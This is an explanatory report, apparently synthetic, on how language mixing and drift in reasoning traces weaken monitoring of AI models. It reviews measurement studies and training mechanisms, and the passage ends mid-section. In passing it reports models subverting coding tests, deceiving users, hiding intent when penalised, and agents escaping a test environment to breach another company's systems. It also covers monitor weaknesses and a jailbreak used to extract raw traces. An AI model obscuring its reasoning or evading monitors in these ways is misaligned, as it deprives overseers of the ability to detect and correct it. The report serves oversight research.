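# Overseeing AI models that reason or act in languages their overseers cannot read

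## Background: how a model's reasoning is read, and where language gets in the way

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace (or simply a trace). Developers read traces, or have other AI models read them, to catch a model that is cheating on a task, misleading a user or preparing to do something nobody asked for. The check works only if the reader can understand the text. Models sometimes reason in a language other than the user's, switch languages mid-sentence, or start to use wording that belongs to no particular language. How much this weakens the check depends on who is reading the trace.

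### The trace and its monitor

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes each new token from all the text before it, including what it has already written. When asked for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a model may write that the squares are 9 and 16, then that they sum to 25, then that the root is 5, and it can use each step to compute the next. On a programming task, the written reasoning may run to many pages and include a remark that changing the test would be easier than fixing the code. Delaney, Guest and Araujo recount in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that researchers have caught models doing this.

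A monitor is a person or, more often, a second AI model that reads a model's trace, actions or outputs and flags problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. The automated monitor receives the task, the trace, a record of what the model did and instructions on what to look for. It returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If the monitor flags a problem, the developer's system can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person.

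Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it can see. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) adds that monitorability depends on the monitor. This matters a good deal for language, because the same trace can be easy for one reader to check and useless to another.

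### Why developers rely on traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, makes the best-known case for reading a model's written reasoning. It treats that reasoning as a useful way to see the model's intentions, but one that is easy to lose. The paper gives two reasons why reading it should work.

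One is that a model has to write out some of its reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers each time they compute a token. Information from a high layer can return to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes a token and then takes it as input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can perform in one pass must therefore go through the trace at some point.

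The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and what they write can be frank. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from the traces of misbehaving models. They consider this habit less dependable than the need to reason in writing, since a model might drop it.

The argument from layers shows that some of the information a model uses on a hard task is in the trace, but not that anyone can understand it. The position paper concedes that a model could in principle use its tokens with private meanings. It argues that this is unlikely because models first learn from vast amounts of human text, which gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. But people use words in thousands of languages, and this tendency is the only reason to expect a trace to be readable in any particular one. The argument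 from layers applies equally to all of them, since a model can use an intermediate result written in Chinese as well as one written in English.

There is decent evidence that reading traces helps. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that trace monitoring caught models subverting coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on problems that were too hard. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the approach more widely, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed something in the model's input or surroundings and checked whether a monitor could find evidence that the change influenced the model's behaviour. In others, the model got a correct answer and the monitor had to find evidence of a valid route to it. In a third group, the monitor had to detect properties that researchers could establish from the outcome, such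 as whether the model completed a forbidden side task. Monitors that read traces usually detected more than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Most of the frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that monitors caught GPT-5 carrying out a hidden side task 52% of the time on average when they could not see its reasoning trace, and 80% when they could. The gain was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of its traces, or because monitors already caught it very often without seeing any trace. The set of tasks was small, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

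A real incident offers similar evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, which says that its current trace monitor would have "paged our security team more than a day before" the models got in if it had been running. This is the company's estimate of how its own tool would have performed.

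Traces are still not sufficient on their own, because a harmful act that takes little reasoning may leave no sign in the trace. This is one reason the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls trace monitoring one layer of defence among several.

The fragility comes mostly from training. Developers now improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on an automatic check of the final answer. The check might compare a number with the known solution or run a program against tests. It does not cover the reasoning, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the trace is in English, Chinese or a private shorthand. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained with such outcome-based rewards drifted away from legible English, and they warn that much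 more of this training could make traces harder to read.

Rewarding readable, well-behaved traces directly is the obvious remedy, but it is risky. When OpenAI penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their traces, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. Rewarding a model for staying in one language is much milder than penalising it for stating bad intentions, but it still acts on the trace, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers against training traces to look nice, other things being equal.

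More recent work suggests that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they scale, though it bases this on two measures that it calls imperfect proxies.

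### Legible traces and faithful traces

A trace is legible to a reader who can follow its meaning. It is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A trace can have either property without the other.

Suppose a maths question arrives with the answer written in a note at the bottom. The model takes its answer from the note, but its trace consists of three lines of English algebra that end at the same number. The trace is legible, because anyone who reads English can follow the algebra, but unfaithful, because the algebra had nothing to do with the answer. A trace can also mislead when the model does use it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school arithmetic with no monitor and no incentive to hide anything, makes the point that a model may need its trace to reach the answer even though the derivation a monitor would read there is wrong.

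An example of the opposite failure comes from the grading instructions that Emmons and colleagues wrote for an AI grader. The question asks, in English, for the hypotenuse of the 3-4-5 triangle. The trace is one long German sentence that works through Pythagoras' theorem and arrives at 5. The instructions give it 0 out of 4 for legibility and 4 out of 4 for "coverage", meaning that the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The researchers say that they are not measuring faithfulness, and a trace with full coverage can still be unfaithful, because the model may have written the derivation after settling on the answer. But if the model used the German sentence to reach its answer, the trace is faithful, and a reader who knows no German still cannot follow it.

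*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of a trace's faithfulness does not establish its monitorability, or the reverse. A trace may track the model's computation closely and still be of no use to a particular monitor. A monitor may also catch misbehaviour from a trace whose faithfulness nobody has verified. This distinction limits what translation can do. A flawless German-to-English translation would solve the problem in the triangle example, but the sham algebra would misrepresent the model's reasoning in any language.

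### Who is reading

In practice, a model's overseers are the developer's staff, an automated monitor and the user. They can read different languages and do not all see the same text.

Staff see very little of the traffic themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes five layers, in order: probes on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. Staff reviewed those alerts. On these figures, they looked at no more than about one run in ten thousand, each selected by a model.

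If a flagged trace is in Chinese, an English-speaking reviewer cannot tell whether the alert is sound. The monitor model may have had no trouble reading it, because it was trained on text in many languages, with Chinese among the most common. Emmons and colleagues allow for this gap by measuring what a human can follow and treating the result as a lower bound on monitorability in general. Measurement is needed to determine how far that bound can be trusted in less common languages, and whether it helps to machine-translate a trace before the monitor reads it.

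Many users never see a model's raw reasoning trace. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern models in use, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models expose only summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic offers several display modes, one of which returns the raw trace. The survey treats both arrangements as forms of access for an outside verifier.

The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish raw traces, arguing that public scrutiny would push them to sanitise the text. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but make no recommendation either way.

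Even a user with full access to a model's reasoning may be unable to read it. If a model answers a Yoruba question after reasoning in English, the developer's staff and the monitor can read the trace, but a user who reads only Yoruba cannot. Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training models. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) notes that many languages lack large-scale reasoning data in particular.

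Emmons and colleagues score legibility from this user's point of view. They assume that the first person to check a model's output is the person who wrote the prompt, so an English trace in response to a Chinese prompt scores 0. They admit that the rule is strict and suggest that a later version might accept any high-resource language. The score would then better reflect what a developer's staff can read, but it would also count the English trace behind the Yoruba answer as legible.

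### The cases

In the simplest case, the whole trace is in one human language that the reader does not know, like the German sentence about the triangle. The reader can get the meaning from a good translation or from someone who knows the language.

A trace may also show language mixing, which is the use of languages other than the prompt's. Each change of language is called a switch. The frequency of mixing can vary widely between settings. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found it in 77.4% of the model QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese maths prompts, but in 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Someone who knows only one of the languages can read only parts of the trace, and may miss the part that matters.

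Language drift occurs when a reasoning trace moves away from ordinary usage in any language, towards odd words, shorthand or apparent nonsense. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions" from a trace by OpenAI's o3 model. Every word is English, but knowing English doesn't help a reader understand the phrase. Translation can't help either, because there is no community of speakers whose usage would settle what the phrase means.

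Language can be a barrier to overseeing a model's actions as well as the reasoning it writes beforehand. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things that overseers can inspect: internal activations, traces, external actions and communication between agents. Actions and communication often consist of text. An agent working for an English-speaking team might run a web search in Russian, leave a code comment in Hindi or send another agent instructions in Chinese. A monitor that checks only actions would still have to read these.

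Computation that a model never writes down as words is a different but growing problem. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with problems that would take about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

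## Observed traces: when models switch language and how often

### The first reports

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave one of the first detailed accounts of language mixing in *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero learned to reason through RLVR alone, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags. During training, its score on a hard American maths contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and occasionally combined English and Chinese. When DeepSeek then built R1, it added, among other changes, a reward for keeping the trace in the target language. Guo and colleagues warn that R1 may still reason and answer in English when a question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

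Users of OpenAI's o1 model noticed similar language switching in January 2025. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm Think in Chinese* quotes Rishab Jain, who asked why o1 pro had started thinking in Chinese when none of the conversation's five or more messages were in Chinese. In *OpenAI's newest AI model is switching languages to Chinese and others*, Jacobs describes o1 starting in English, moving into Chinese, Persian or another language, and then answering in English. The tasks ranged from simple counting to complex problems.

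These anecdotes don't show how often models switch language, because people post the conversations in which a model did something odd and leave out the rest. It is also unclear whether the switches occurred in o1's reasoning itself. OpenAI showed users a model-written summary of that reasoning, so a Chinese sentence could have come from the trace or from the summariser. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) quotes Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, who told TechCrunch more broadly that such observations about a deployed system are "impossible to back up due to how opaque these models are".

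A proper count needs raw traces. Most of the available counts therefore concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### How mixing varies with the prompt, the difficulty and the subject

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) measures language mixing across 15 prompt languages, 7 difficulty levels and 18 subjects. It covers twelve models: R1, six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it (roughly, trained on its outputs), four from Alibaba's Qwen team and one from Google.

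The difficulty levels come from logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver works out who is which from what the characters say about each other, and the puzzles get harder as the number of characters rises from two to eight. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to translate the puzzles from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi and Japanese. The subject areas come from a multilingual version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that ranges from elementary maths to professional medicine.

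To measure mixing, they split each trace at its line breaks and ran a language detector on every line, which gave them the share of lines in each language. They then averaged these shares over all the traces in a dataset and calculated the entropy of the result. Entropy here measures how evenly the lines are spread over different languages:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is one language's share. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dataset that is 50% English, 20% French and 30% Chinese. The three languages contribute 0.347, 0.322 and 0.361, so the entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If every line is in the same language, the only share is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. An even split between two languages gives 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33.

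The measure has some limitations that matter for oversight. Entropy doesn't depend on which languages are used, so a model that gets a Hindi puzzle and reasons about it entirely in English scores 0, even though the user may not be able to read any of the reasoning. Because the researchers average over traces before computing entropy, a dataset with half its traces wholly in French and half wholly in English would score 0.69, although no trace switches language. And a detector that gives each line one label will usually miss a single foreign word.

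On the puzzles, R1 and three of its distilled versions had these entropies (the number in a distilled model's name is its size in billions of parameters):

| Prompt language | R1 | R1-14B | R1-32B | R1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
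| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing is most common when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese. English prompts had the lowest entropy in every model except R1, which scored very slightly lower on Japanese prompts. The Chinese results fit this conclusion less well, because R1 scored higher on Chinese prompts than on Arabic or Japanese ones. R1's score of 0.01 for Japanese is hard to interpret on its own, because R1 would get the same score by reasoning almost entirely in Japanese or almost entirely in English. French prompts produced a lot of mixing in all four models, even though French has plenty of training text.

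Some traces mix more than two languages. Given Arabic prompts, R1-70B wrote traces containing Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese, while R1-32B used Arabic, English, Spanish and Chinese. Some of the Persian may be Arabic that a detector misidentified, since the two languages share most of their alphabet. A reviewer who reads only Arabic and English would miss parts of these traces.

Mixing mostly increased with difficulty. Across most models and languages, it rose with the number of characters in the puzzles, and it also tended to rise with difficulty on the exam. R1-70B's entropy was 0.11 on elementary maths, 0.32 on high-school maths and 0.39 on college maths. From high school to college, it rose by the same amount in chemistry (0.20 to 0.27) and slightly less in physics (0.27 to 0.32). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mixed far more than the other models on this exam. Its entropy rose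 from 0.51 on elementary maths to 0.84 on college maths, where the others were all between 0.35 and 0.40.

Science, technology and maths subjects also had higher entropy than the humanities and social sciences. The models were about equally accurate in both groups, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of subject rather than to difficulty. Part of the gap may instead come from how the researchers labelled lines. They marked a line "unknown" when the detector was less than 50% confident about it, and these lines usually either mixed languages or were mostly symbols. Algebra has many more symbol-heavy lines than moral philosophy. If unknown lines count as their own category, algebra will raise the entropy even when the model never changes language.

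The models mostly gave their final answers in the language of the prompt, even when their traces mixed languages. A person or monitor that sees only the answer therefore gets little hint of the mixing.

Wang and colleagues excluded traces in which the model kept reasoning without ever reaching an answer. This is reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but it may well remove some of the strangest text.

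### Counting switches between English and Chinese

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, by Li, Xin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a finer count for one pair of languages, English and Chinese. The researchers gave models the 500 maths problems in the MATH500 set in both languages. They removed formulas, digits, Greek letters, function names such as "sin" and short strings of capitals such as "ABC", because an equation looks much the same in either language. They then counted a switch each time the remaining text changed between Chinese characters and Latin letters.

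This method catches single foreign words that a line-by-line detector misses, but it can't detect a switch from English to Spanish because both use Latin letters.

| Model | Chinese prompts with a switch | Switches per Chinese prompt | Share of tokens not in Chinese | English prompts with a switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
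| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |

The last model in the table is an ordinary chat model, which the researchers prompted to write out long reasoning for comparison with the others. QwQ-32B was released after QwQ-32B-Preview and mixes languages on far fewer problems. Li and colleagues suspect that its developers added some constraint on language.

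The averages per prompt include problems on which the model never switched languages. Almost three quarters of R1's responses to Chinese prompts had no switch, so the rest must have averaged about 16 switches each. Yet less than half a percent of R1's tokens were outside Chinese, so R1 was evidently inserting English words and short phrases and returning immediately to Chinese.

For an overseer who reads only English, the most useful result in the Chinese and English columns is that how much they can read depends mainly on the language of the prompt and little on mixing. On Chinese prompts, about 96% of what QwQ-32B-Preview wrote was in Chinese, which this overseer can't read. The switches were into English, so removing them would leave the overseer slightly worse off. On English prompts, the traces were almost entirely in English, with switches in about 3 problems out of 500 for QwQ-32B-Preview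 and in none for R1. (Zero out of 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.) Mixing does make traces on Chinese prompts less readable for a Chinese reader who knows no English, but it affects only about 4% of the tokens even with the model that mixed most.

The users who complained about o1 had written in English and got Chinese, a switch that the Pennsylvania group hardly ever saw. When it did happen, it could be quite harmless. In one trace about an invented currency of Trinkets, Blinkets and Drinkets, QwQ-32B-Preview reasons in English for many lines, writes "一致的结果是6 Trinkets" ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets"), and returns to English in the next sentence. None of this establishes how often o1 switched, since o1 is a different model with different training.

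The R1-Zero row is puzzling because DeepSeek presented mixing as a fault of R1-Zero that it tried to train out of R1, yet here R1-Zero switched on 10.9% of Chinese prompts and R1 on 27.1%. Li and colleagues point out the contradiction and suggest that it may come from their use of greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. DeepSeek instead sampled from R1-Zero during training, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If an English word has a 10% chance of being the next token in a Chinese sentence, sampling will produce it about one time in ten and greedy decoding never will. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by running R1-Zero both ways.

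The disagreement also depends on the choice of measure. Although R1-Zero switched less often, 0.82% of its tokens were outside Chinese, more than double R1's 0.38%. R1-Zero must have either stayed in English longer after switching from Chinese or written some traces in English from the start. DeepSeek's language reward depends on the proportion of words in the target language, not the number of switches. By the similar measure of token share, R1 did better than R1-Zero, as DeepSeek intended.

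### What the switches look like

Li and colleagues read QwQ-32B-Preview's traces and describe four patterns of switching. In the translations below, italics mark the words the model wrote in English.

| Pattern | Example from a trace | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single word or phrase, for precision or brevity | 因为除法会 undefined | because the division becomes *undefined* |
| An English technical term | 我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法 | I remember there is a method called *polynomial long division* |
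| A stock phrase for checking or answering | wait a minute, 我需要确认一下这个结论 | *Wait a minute*, I need to double-check this conclusion |
| A complete change of language when the model is stuck | 也许我还需要进一步化简。或者,maybe I made a mistake | Perhaps I still need to simplify further. Or, *maybe I made a mistake* |

The most common switches involve only a word or phrase. The researchers think the model often picks whichever word is clearer or shorter. For example, "undefined" is one token, while the Chinese candidates take two and are more ambiguous. 无意义 can also mean "meaningless", and 未定义 may suggest that nobody has defined the thing yet. Chinese words also appear in English text, as in "相似 triangles" (similar triangles). Anyone who knows both languages can read such text without much trouble. A person or monitor that knows only one can usually follow the argument but may not understand its key term.

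In the last pattern, the model continues in English after the switch, so a reader who doesn't know English can't understand anything that follows. This tends to happen on harder problems, after the model has failed to find a solution or noticed a mistake, and the model often still fails afterwards. The text after the switch would be useful to a monitor that looks for models giving up on hard problems, because it shows what the model does once it is stuck.

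Longer traces had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of text outside the prompt's language. Harder problems led to longer traces, so this agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that mixing rose on harder puzzles and exam subjects. The two groups counted in very different ways, which makes their agreement somewhat stronger evidence. A line-by-line detector would register few of the switches in the first three rows of the table, so the entropy figures must mostly reflect whole lines in another language. The detailed evidence on patterns is narrower because it comes from one model, which mixes languages unusually often, on maths problems in two languages.

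### Drift into unreadable wording

Drift is harder to count than switching because standard language detectors have no category for text that is nearly English. One approach is to grade how hard each trace is to read. A researcher who posts as Jozdien did this for 14 models in the paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ produced illegible traces, while those from Anthropic's Claude models were clearer.

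The finding about R1 has not held up well. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by another author, describes a rerun of the R1 experiment on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rerun used Jozdien's code and changed only the company that hosted the model. With the original host, Targon, R1's average illegibility score was 4.30, and 29.4% of the traces scored above 7. With the new host, Novita, the average was 2.30 and no trace scored above 5. Both hosts apparently ran R1 with numbers stored at the same reduced precision, so precision is not an obvious explanation for the difference. In the comments on the note, another researcher reports similar difficulty reproducing the original result.

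Much of R1's apparent drift may therefore have come from how one company was running it. Jozdien's broader claim could still hold, since it also concerned other models, but a figure for R1's legibility means little without the name of the host. The switch counts above call for the same caution, because Li and colleagues reached the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts. The gap between R1 and R1-Zero could partly reflect where each was running.

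The evidence of drift in OpenAI's models is stronger, because it comes from people who read the raw traces at length. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has studied the traces in joint work with OpenAI. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Apollo's Bronson Schoen describes words that recur in them, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim", "watchers" and "marinade". The host reads out a passage that begins "let's inspect vantage of conversation, myself as ChatGPT, with tools" and soon becomes much harder to follow. The model was filling in a multiple-choice survey about which new capabilities it would like, at a point in the test when nobody had put it under any pressure.

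Schoen's team compared how often these words appeared in the models' reasoning and in web text from 2017, before language models had written much of the web. Early in training, the models used the words about as rarely as the web text did. The rate then rose enormously as OpenAI trained the models to be more capable. The models used the words more often per token of reasoning on ordinary science questions than in tests of their honesty and intentions. This counts against the idea that the vocabulary is a code for concealing bad behaviour, since the models had less to conceal on the science questions.

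Apollo tried to work out what each word in this vocabulary meant, but found that the meanings were not consistent. Schoen informally estimates that the words make sense about a third of the time. "Illusions" sometimes has roughly its English meaning, as in giving the illusion of passing a test, and sometimes has no apparent meaning. "Watchers" seems more coherent, but its meaning changed during training. The model at first tended to use it for something inside the task, such as a program that checks the answer, and later more often used it for somebody outside the task who might be judging the model. The models also get stuck repeating the same few words, and in one trace a model wrote that it needed to get "marinade" out of its brain.

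This makes it difficult to prove that a trace shows misbehaviour, because a sceptic can nearly always find another reading of an ambiguous sentence. Schoen recalls that ruling out such readings was probably the most time-consuming part of a joint paper with OpenAI. Schoen still finds messy traces less worrying than very clear ones, because a messy trace suggests that training has put little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good. A model that writes polished traces may have learned to write what its readers like. This argument is sensible, but it does little to help a monitor decide what a phrase like "disclaim illusions" means.

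According to Schoen, OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards sometimes replace the last word of a sentence with a blank inside quotation marks, so a reader of the trace can see that the model needs to remember something but not what it is. Schoen also mentions online complaints that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable start using private terms during long tasks. Those complaints are presumably about text written for users, and they suggest that Claude models are no longer an obvious exception.

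### Counts for models whose traces are hidden

The best recent figures on foreign words in a closed model's traces also come from Apollo. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's testing and safety) for a coding model, reports Apollo's tests of a near-final version. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens (about one in 180) were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% (about one in 6,000) for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

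The foreign words often made sense as substitutions in an otherwise English sentence, like "相似 triangles" in the QwQ trace. They were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Mixing and drift can therefore occur together, and both may be worst in the unfinished traces that Wang and colleagues set aside.

The thirtyfold increase started from a tiny share, and an English reader could still follow most of these sentences. However, a count of non-Latin scripts misses any words in Spanish, German or Vietnamese, so 0.55% is not the full share of foreign words. Apollo's tests were also designed to detect deception and sabotage, and the rate might be different in everyday programming. Still, the comparison shows that the problem need not fade as developers release new models. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer non-Latin tokens than GPT-5, but GPT-5.3-Codex had far more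 than either.

An outsider could not have made this count. Willison (2026), a programmer who maintains a tool for running language models, notes that the tool can now display the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI sends it only a summary. A language detector run on a summary measures only the summary's language. The trace behind an English summary may be in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two, and a one-word switch will almost certainly not appear in the summary.

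Researchers recently obtained some raw traces from frontier models without permission, by switching models partway through a conversation and using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions). The Cognitive Revolution reports that the developers have since closed this route. Schoen recognised several familiar words in the leaked traces, which are useful as examples but a poor basis for estimating a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how typical they are. For models whose developers release only summaries, the public has to rely on figures from the developer or from testers it gives access to, such as Apollo.

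## Theory and internal measurements: why training leads models to mix languages

A reasoning model goes through several kinds of training, which affect its language in different ways. In the first, pretraining, the model learns languages by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. According to *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, little of this text mixes languages, because people mix them more in speech than in writing, but there is enough for a model to pick up the habit. The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-32B, which has had only pretraining, switched language on 14.8% of Chinese maths prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* also attributes R1-Zero's mixing to pretraining, because R1-Zero's base model learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese.

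Developers of chat models then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses, followed by reinforcement learning from human ratings. People mostly write the examples in one language and prefer to read answers in one language, so both steps discourage mixing. After these steps, the Qwen model's rate fell from 14.8% to 8.8%, and the share of its tokens outside Chinese fell from 1.42% to 0.23%.

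RLVR, which ignores the language of the steps, removes that discouragement. In the Pennsylvania comparison, the models that had been through RLVR mixed most, with QwQ-32B-Preview the extreme case. But finished models differ in much more than one training stage, and the group calls its claim about RLVR preliminary. R1-Zero doesn't fit the claim well, since it mixed on 10.9% of Chinese prompts, against 32.2% for the pretrained model it came from. (The researchers disregard the 32.2%, because the pretrained model rambled and often failed to stop.)

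A cleaner test follows one model through the stages of training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group based mainly at the University of Luxembourg, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* They gave the model 70 competition maths problems in each of several languages, asked it to reason in the language of the problem, and counted how often at least half of the trace was in that language. The released model met that threshold 39.8% of the time on average across Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. It nearly always complied in Chinese and Russian, but nearly always reasoned in English when asked to use Spanish, French or Arabic.

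The Luxembourg group then fine-tuned the model on about 43,000 traces in six languages, and the figure rose to 99.4%. After they added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and ignored language, it fell to 8.7%, and the model went back to reasoning in English. They did each training run only once, so small differences mean little, but a fall of 90 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning teaches whatever language pattern is in its examples, and doesn't inherently favor one language per trace or the user's language.

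After the fine-tuning, 21.1% of responses to non-English problems never finished, mostly because the model got stuck in a loop, compared with 3.2% of responses to English problems. An unfinished response usually gets no reward, so an attempt that switched to English probably had a better chance of getting one, which likely explains why English prevailed.

### How a reward for answers changes the language of the steps

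DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common algorithm for RLVR. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts (16 in DeepSeek's case), and an automatic checker gives each one a reward. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. This number is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

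Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The training step makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, whether it is part of a key step of algebra or a passing "wait a minute".

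Now suppose the question was in Chinese, both correct attempts used some English, and both wrong attempts were entirely in Chinese. The training step makes the English words more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on language. The model will then mix languages a little more often in its next attempts, which gives later steps more mixing to reinforce. If one correct attempt and one wrong attempt had used English, the increase from the first would roughly cancel the decrease from the second. If all four attempts had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

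So mixing grows if it tends to accompany success among attempts at the same question. GRPO reinforces it regardless of why the two go together. English may have helped, the model may have remembered a method from an English textbook and used the English term with it, or it may have been luck. If two of four attempts are correct and two are mixed, the mixed attempts will be the correct ones by chance one time in six. Luck should mostly average out over thousands of questions, but a real association will not.

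*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows this happening during training. The researchers used GRPO to train small models on grade-school maths problems translated into five languages. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian problems, the model switched to English. The share of Ukrainian words in its responses fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from about 54% to 71%. Both changes happened between roughly step 100 and step 250. The paper gives the same explanation as above, that attempts in English succeeded more often, received positive advantages and so became more common.

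Two other results in the paper support this account. When the researchers sampled the model's attempts less randomly, so that it produced English by chance less often, about 80% of the words stayed Ukrainian, though accuracy ended up five to seven points lower. Training on harder problems also increased switching. Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on grade-school problems, but only 14.5% when the training included harder ones.

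The amount of pretraining text in a language explains only part of the pattern. Llama kept to Chinese and Japanese, as expected. Qwen abandoned Thai but wrote 99.3% of its words in Ukrainian, which the researchers also class as lower-resource. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another experiment, on a small model, in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero.

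### Mixing at successive checkpoints

In those experiments, models trained on non-English problems moved to English. The Pennsylvania group looked for the same mechanism in a model answering English problems. At each of several checkpoints (saved copies) of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 further trained with GRPO, they compared responses that mixed languages with responses that used only one.

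| Training step | Responses that mixed | Average score when mixed | Average score in one language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
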